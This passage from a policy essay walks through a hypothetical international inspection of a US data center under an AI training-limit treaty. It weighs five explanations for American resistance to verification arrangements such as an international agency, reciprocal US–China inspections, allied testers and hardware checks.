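A hypothetical visit helps show who could stop an inspection. In 2029, an inspector from a new international agency flies to Ohio to check a private data center under an agreement that limits large training runs. A property company owns the building, and a cloud company owns the 20,000 chips inside. The cloud company rents 17,000 chips to an AI company, 1,000 to hospitals and other ordinary customers, and 2,000 to a Pentagon contractor.

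An inspector would need an agreement before travelling, and no existing treaty would be enough. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and has studied how AI could help people make chemical weapons. But Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its safety tests for review. A joint statement by two presidents could get the inspector an invitation and a visa, but it would not give her the right to enter the company's premises.

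The inspector needs either consent or a law to get through the gate. The property company can let her into the building, but it probably cannot consent to a search of equipment and records that belong to the other two companies. If any of the three refuses, federal officials need a statute that authorizes the visit and a warrant from a judge. If Congress had copied the chemical weapons law, officials would find it fairly easy to get a warrant for a site the agency had picked by lottery, but hard to get one for a site that China had accused of cheating.

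Even the consent of all three companies might not be enough. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former adviser in Trump's White House, appeared after the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. It argued that a testing program the government called voluntary was in practice a compulsory licensing system. A company that needed the government's approval for its next release would hesitate to admit a foreign inspector the government did not want.

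Inside, federal escorts take the inspector to the racks, where she starts checking serial numbers. She can do this without seeing any software, but network diagrams might count as controlled technology, so the law authorizing the visit should include an export exemption for her.

Then she reaches a locked hall containing the Pentagon contractor's 2,000 chips. Her hosts will not open it, but they offer to let her measure the power going in and confirm that the hall has only a slow connection to the outside. This protects the military work, but 2,000 chips running for several months is roughly the smallest project that Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch. Beijing would have to accept the uncertainty or, more likely, demand a locked hall of its own.

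A device that copies traffic between chips may also copy the hospitals' patient records, which contracts and privacy law generally oblige the cloud company to protect. The agreement could limit the device to reporting whether the traffic matched what the company had declared, but somebody would have to make sure that it reported nothing else. Engineers from both countries took this device apart before installation, and the inspector now checks its seal. Ansari thinks such equipment need not be impossible to open, as long as opening it leaves a mark, a standard comparable to the IAEA's. If the inspector finds a broken seal, she will need a rule for telling a technician's accident from cheating.

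Last, she asks the AI company for the records of its largest training run and chooses a few hours of it to repeat in the trusted facility. Only the company can consent to this, and if it refuses, officials may need a second warrant. The export exemption becomes important here because a foreign national is asking for code. She also asks to interview two engineers, who could refuse to answer any question that might incriminate them. Their employer would surely want a lawyer in the room.

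American officials would go through a foreign inspector's notes before she left. Congress barred chemical inspectors from sending samples abroad, and it could apply the same rule to recordings from a data center. If it did, her agency and the Chinese government would have to rely on her summary.

Different people could stop this visit at different points. A president who expected to learn nothing from visiting Chinese data centers would not sign the treaty, and thirty-four senators could block a treaty that had been signed. If the inspector did arrive, a sovereigntist would object to letting her through the gate, because that would give a foreign official power over an American business. The Pentagon would object to her entering the locked hall, and the AI company would object when she asked for its code.

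### Four arrangements

An international agency with short-notice rights would resemble the OPCW. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an international AI agency that would start by testing models and try inspecting data centers only later. Countries without approved regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. That threat would persuade most governments but have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

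The United States and China could instead inspect each other. War on the Rocks describes a modest version in which each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on their size. A joint technical staff would compare records with chip inventories and ask for a visit if something looked wrong. In a stricter version, each government would send its own inspectors, as under the INF Treaty.

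A third possibility is to let allied governments test models with the companies' consent, as Britain's AI Security Institute does now. A fourth is to rely on equipment and send few inspectors. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work itself.

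The table shows what each explanation predicts the United States would do, and why. The entries are inferences from the older treaties, and a supporter of an explanation might fill in some of them differently.

| Explanation | International agency with short-notice rights | Reciprocal US–China inspections | Allied testers by company consent | Remote or hardware checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereigntism | Refusal, because American voters cannot remove the inspectors | Refusal, or warrants and escorts for every visit, for the same reason | Acceptance, because the testers have no authority over anyone | Acceptance if Americans run the system; refusal if a foreign body could switch off chips |
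| Two-thirds rule | Defeat or a long list of conditions, because 34 senators can block a treaty | Approval more likely if a Republican president asks, because he can bring Republican votes | No prediction, because the Senate does not vote | Few obstacles if companies install the devices voluntarily; the usual ones if a treaty requires them |
| Defense establishment | Resistance, unless military computing is exempt and the president can refuse a visit | Acceptance at listed sites with military halls closed, because a list gives agencies time to prepare | Acceptance once American agencies have seen the model first | Preference over visitors, because equipment cannot recruit staff, but only after agencies have vetted it |
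| Industry | Opposition, unless staying out would cost companies sales | Stronger opposition, because the inspectors could help Chinese competitors | Support where testing reassures customers or regulators | Support if weights stay secret and the chips sell as well as before |
| Great-power position | Support for inspecting others, with an exemption for the United States | Acceptance only if China is close to an equal, insists on it, and American intelligence cannot do the job alone | Acceptance as long as Washington can stop it | Checks on chips sold abroad and few at home, because foreign buyers need the chips |

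### How the predictions fit the record so far

All five explanations predict that the United States would resist an international agency with short-notice inspection rights. Trump's attacks on global control of AI therefore help little in choosing among them. He repeated the objection at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

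The case of the British testers distinguishes the explanations somewhat better. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the British did. The defense explanation predicts this request, and the power explanation also fits it. Sovereigntism explains it less well, because the British had no authority over anyone and the companies could send them away. The industry explanation also fits less well, because the companies had chosen to share their models and the government overrode them. This is only one request, though, and it came from a White House cyber office rather than from the Pentagon or the CIA.

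The best evidence on remote checks concerns chips abroad. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, effective in 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* described the rule in draft. Operators would have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and the rule would cover any site with the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by current standards. Wasil and colleagues mention an older program, Blue Lantern, through which the State Department checks how foreign buyers use American weapons.

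As the power explanation predicts, Washington obtains information about foreign sites as a condition of sale and gives none in return. But any seller of dangerous goods might set such conditions, and China cannot demand the same because American data centers do not depend on Chinese chips. The rule is therefore weaker evidence of a double standard than the Saudi nuclear agreement is.

The explanations differ most over reciprocal inspections, for which there is no record yet. The power explanation predicts that American acceptance will depend partly on whether US intelligence agencies can monitor China on their own. Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what its chips are training, so Washington would probably need inspectors to enforce a rule about training.

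It is more doubtful that American officials regard China as a near equal. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, quotes the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." War on the Rocks adds that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead has no reason to give its rival early warning of its progress. For now, then, the power explanation predicts refusal, as sovereigntism and the industry explanation do.

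That could change if China caught up, or if American officials stopped believing that a lead would last. Even then, the two governments might not agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while American negotiators were asking for seven. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

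### Companies that want scrutiny and a president who rejects global control

Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside evaluators into their offices, while Trump rejects international oversight. This seems hard to reconcile with the industry explanation, which predicts that Washington will want roughly what the companies want.

Trump's position is closer to the companies' than it appears, because his September accord with them relies on private auditors, as their own offers do. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord does not name the auditors, set detailed standards for their tests or assign a federal agency to supervise compliance. The industry explanation accounts well for this common ground, but it does not explain why Trump is so hostile to a global regulator that the companies have not campaigned against.

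Sovereigntism best explains his language, because a company can dismiss a private auditor, but Americans could not vote away a global regulator's authority. It explains the government's actions less well, because neither the British testers nor Anthropic's foreign customers, whom Washington cut off in June, had any authority over Americans.

The defense and power explanations together explain both the private audits and the restrictions on foreigners. Together they suggest that Washington tolerates outsiders as long as it can decide what they see and when they leave. This combination fits the government's behavior so far better than the other explanations do, but it fits rather loosely, since most governments would like that much control and many other policies would also be consistent with it.

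### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several events in the next few years could provide better evidence:

- The same president will soon face a different Senate. Democrats take control in January 2027, while Trump can stay in office until January 2029. If he still refuses to negotiate any inspection agreement with a Senate friendlier to one, the two-thirds rule is probably not what stops him. An ordinary bill would be a sharper test. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks AI legislation could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have pushed for action. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. If Congress passed a bill to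 admit foreign inspectors with a warrant and Trump vetoed it, the main obstacle would be the president.

- A new president could face nearly the same Senate. The test can't be exact in 2029, because a third of the Senate's seats are up for election along with the presidency. But if the parties' shares changed little and the new president accepted inspections that Trump had refused, the president's own beliefs would look more important than the Senate's rule. American power would hardly have changed in the meantime either, so the result would also count against the power explanation.

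- Washington could have to choose who operates identical equipment. Suppose it could accept the same monitoring devices from an American agency that shared its results or from an international body. If both would learn the same things, an objection only to the international body would support sovereigntism. An objection to both would support the defense explanation.

- Congress could require American examiners. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI companies and compares them to the Pentagon staff who already work in contractors' factories. If companies accepted these examiners and then fought foreign ones with the same access, their concern would be who received the information. If they fought both, they would probably be objecting to inspection itself.

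- Other countries could put a price on refusal. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept tests and independent audits. If they added foreign inspections to those conditions, American AI companies would be in much the same position as chemical exporters in 1997. The industry explanation predicts that the companies would ask Washington to admit the inspectors and that Washington would agree. The power explanation predicts that Washington would threaten those countries with tariffs or chip restrictions instead.

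- The United States could restrain itself first. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry. It is unlikely to become law under Trump. If it did, Washington would have a much stronger reason to find out what Chinese companies were building, and the power explanation predicts that it would then offer more access at home.

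A serious Chinese offer of reciprocal access would be the most informative event. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the November meeting and mentions no such offer.

Suppose Xi offered American officials monthly visits to China's largest data centers in exchange for the same access in the United States. The power explanation predicts that the president would be interested if American intelligence agencies could not otherwise learn what was happening in the Chinese centers and Washington saw China as close to an equal. The defense explanation predicts that American agencies would object once the offer looked real, as they did in 1987, and that the list of American sites open to inspection would then shrink.

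The sovereignty explanation predicts that sovereigntists would object even if that list contained no military work and the agencies were satisfied. If the agencies were satisfied but the deal collapsed after the AI companies lobbied against it, the industry explanation would gain the most support.
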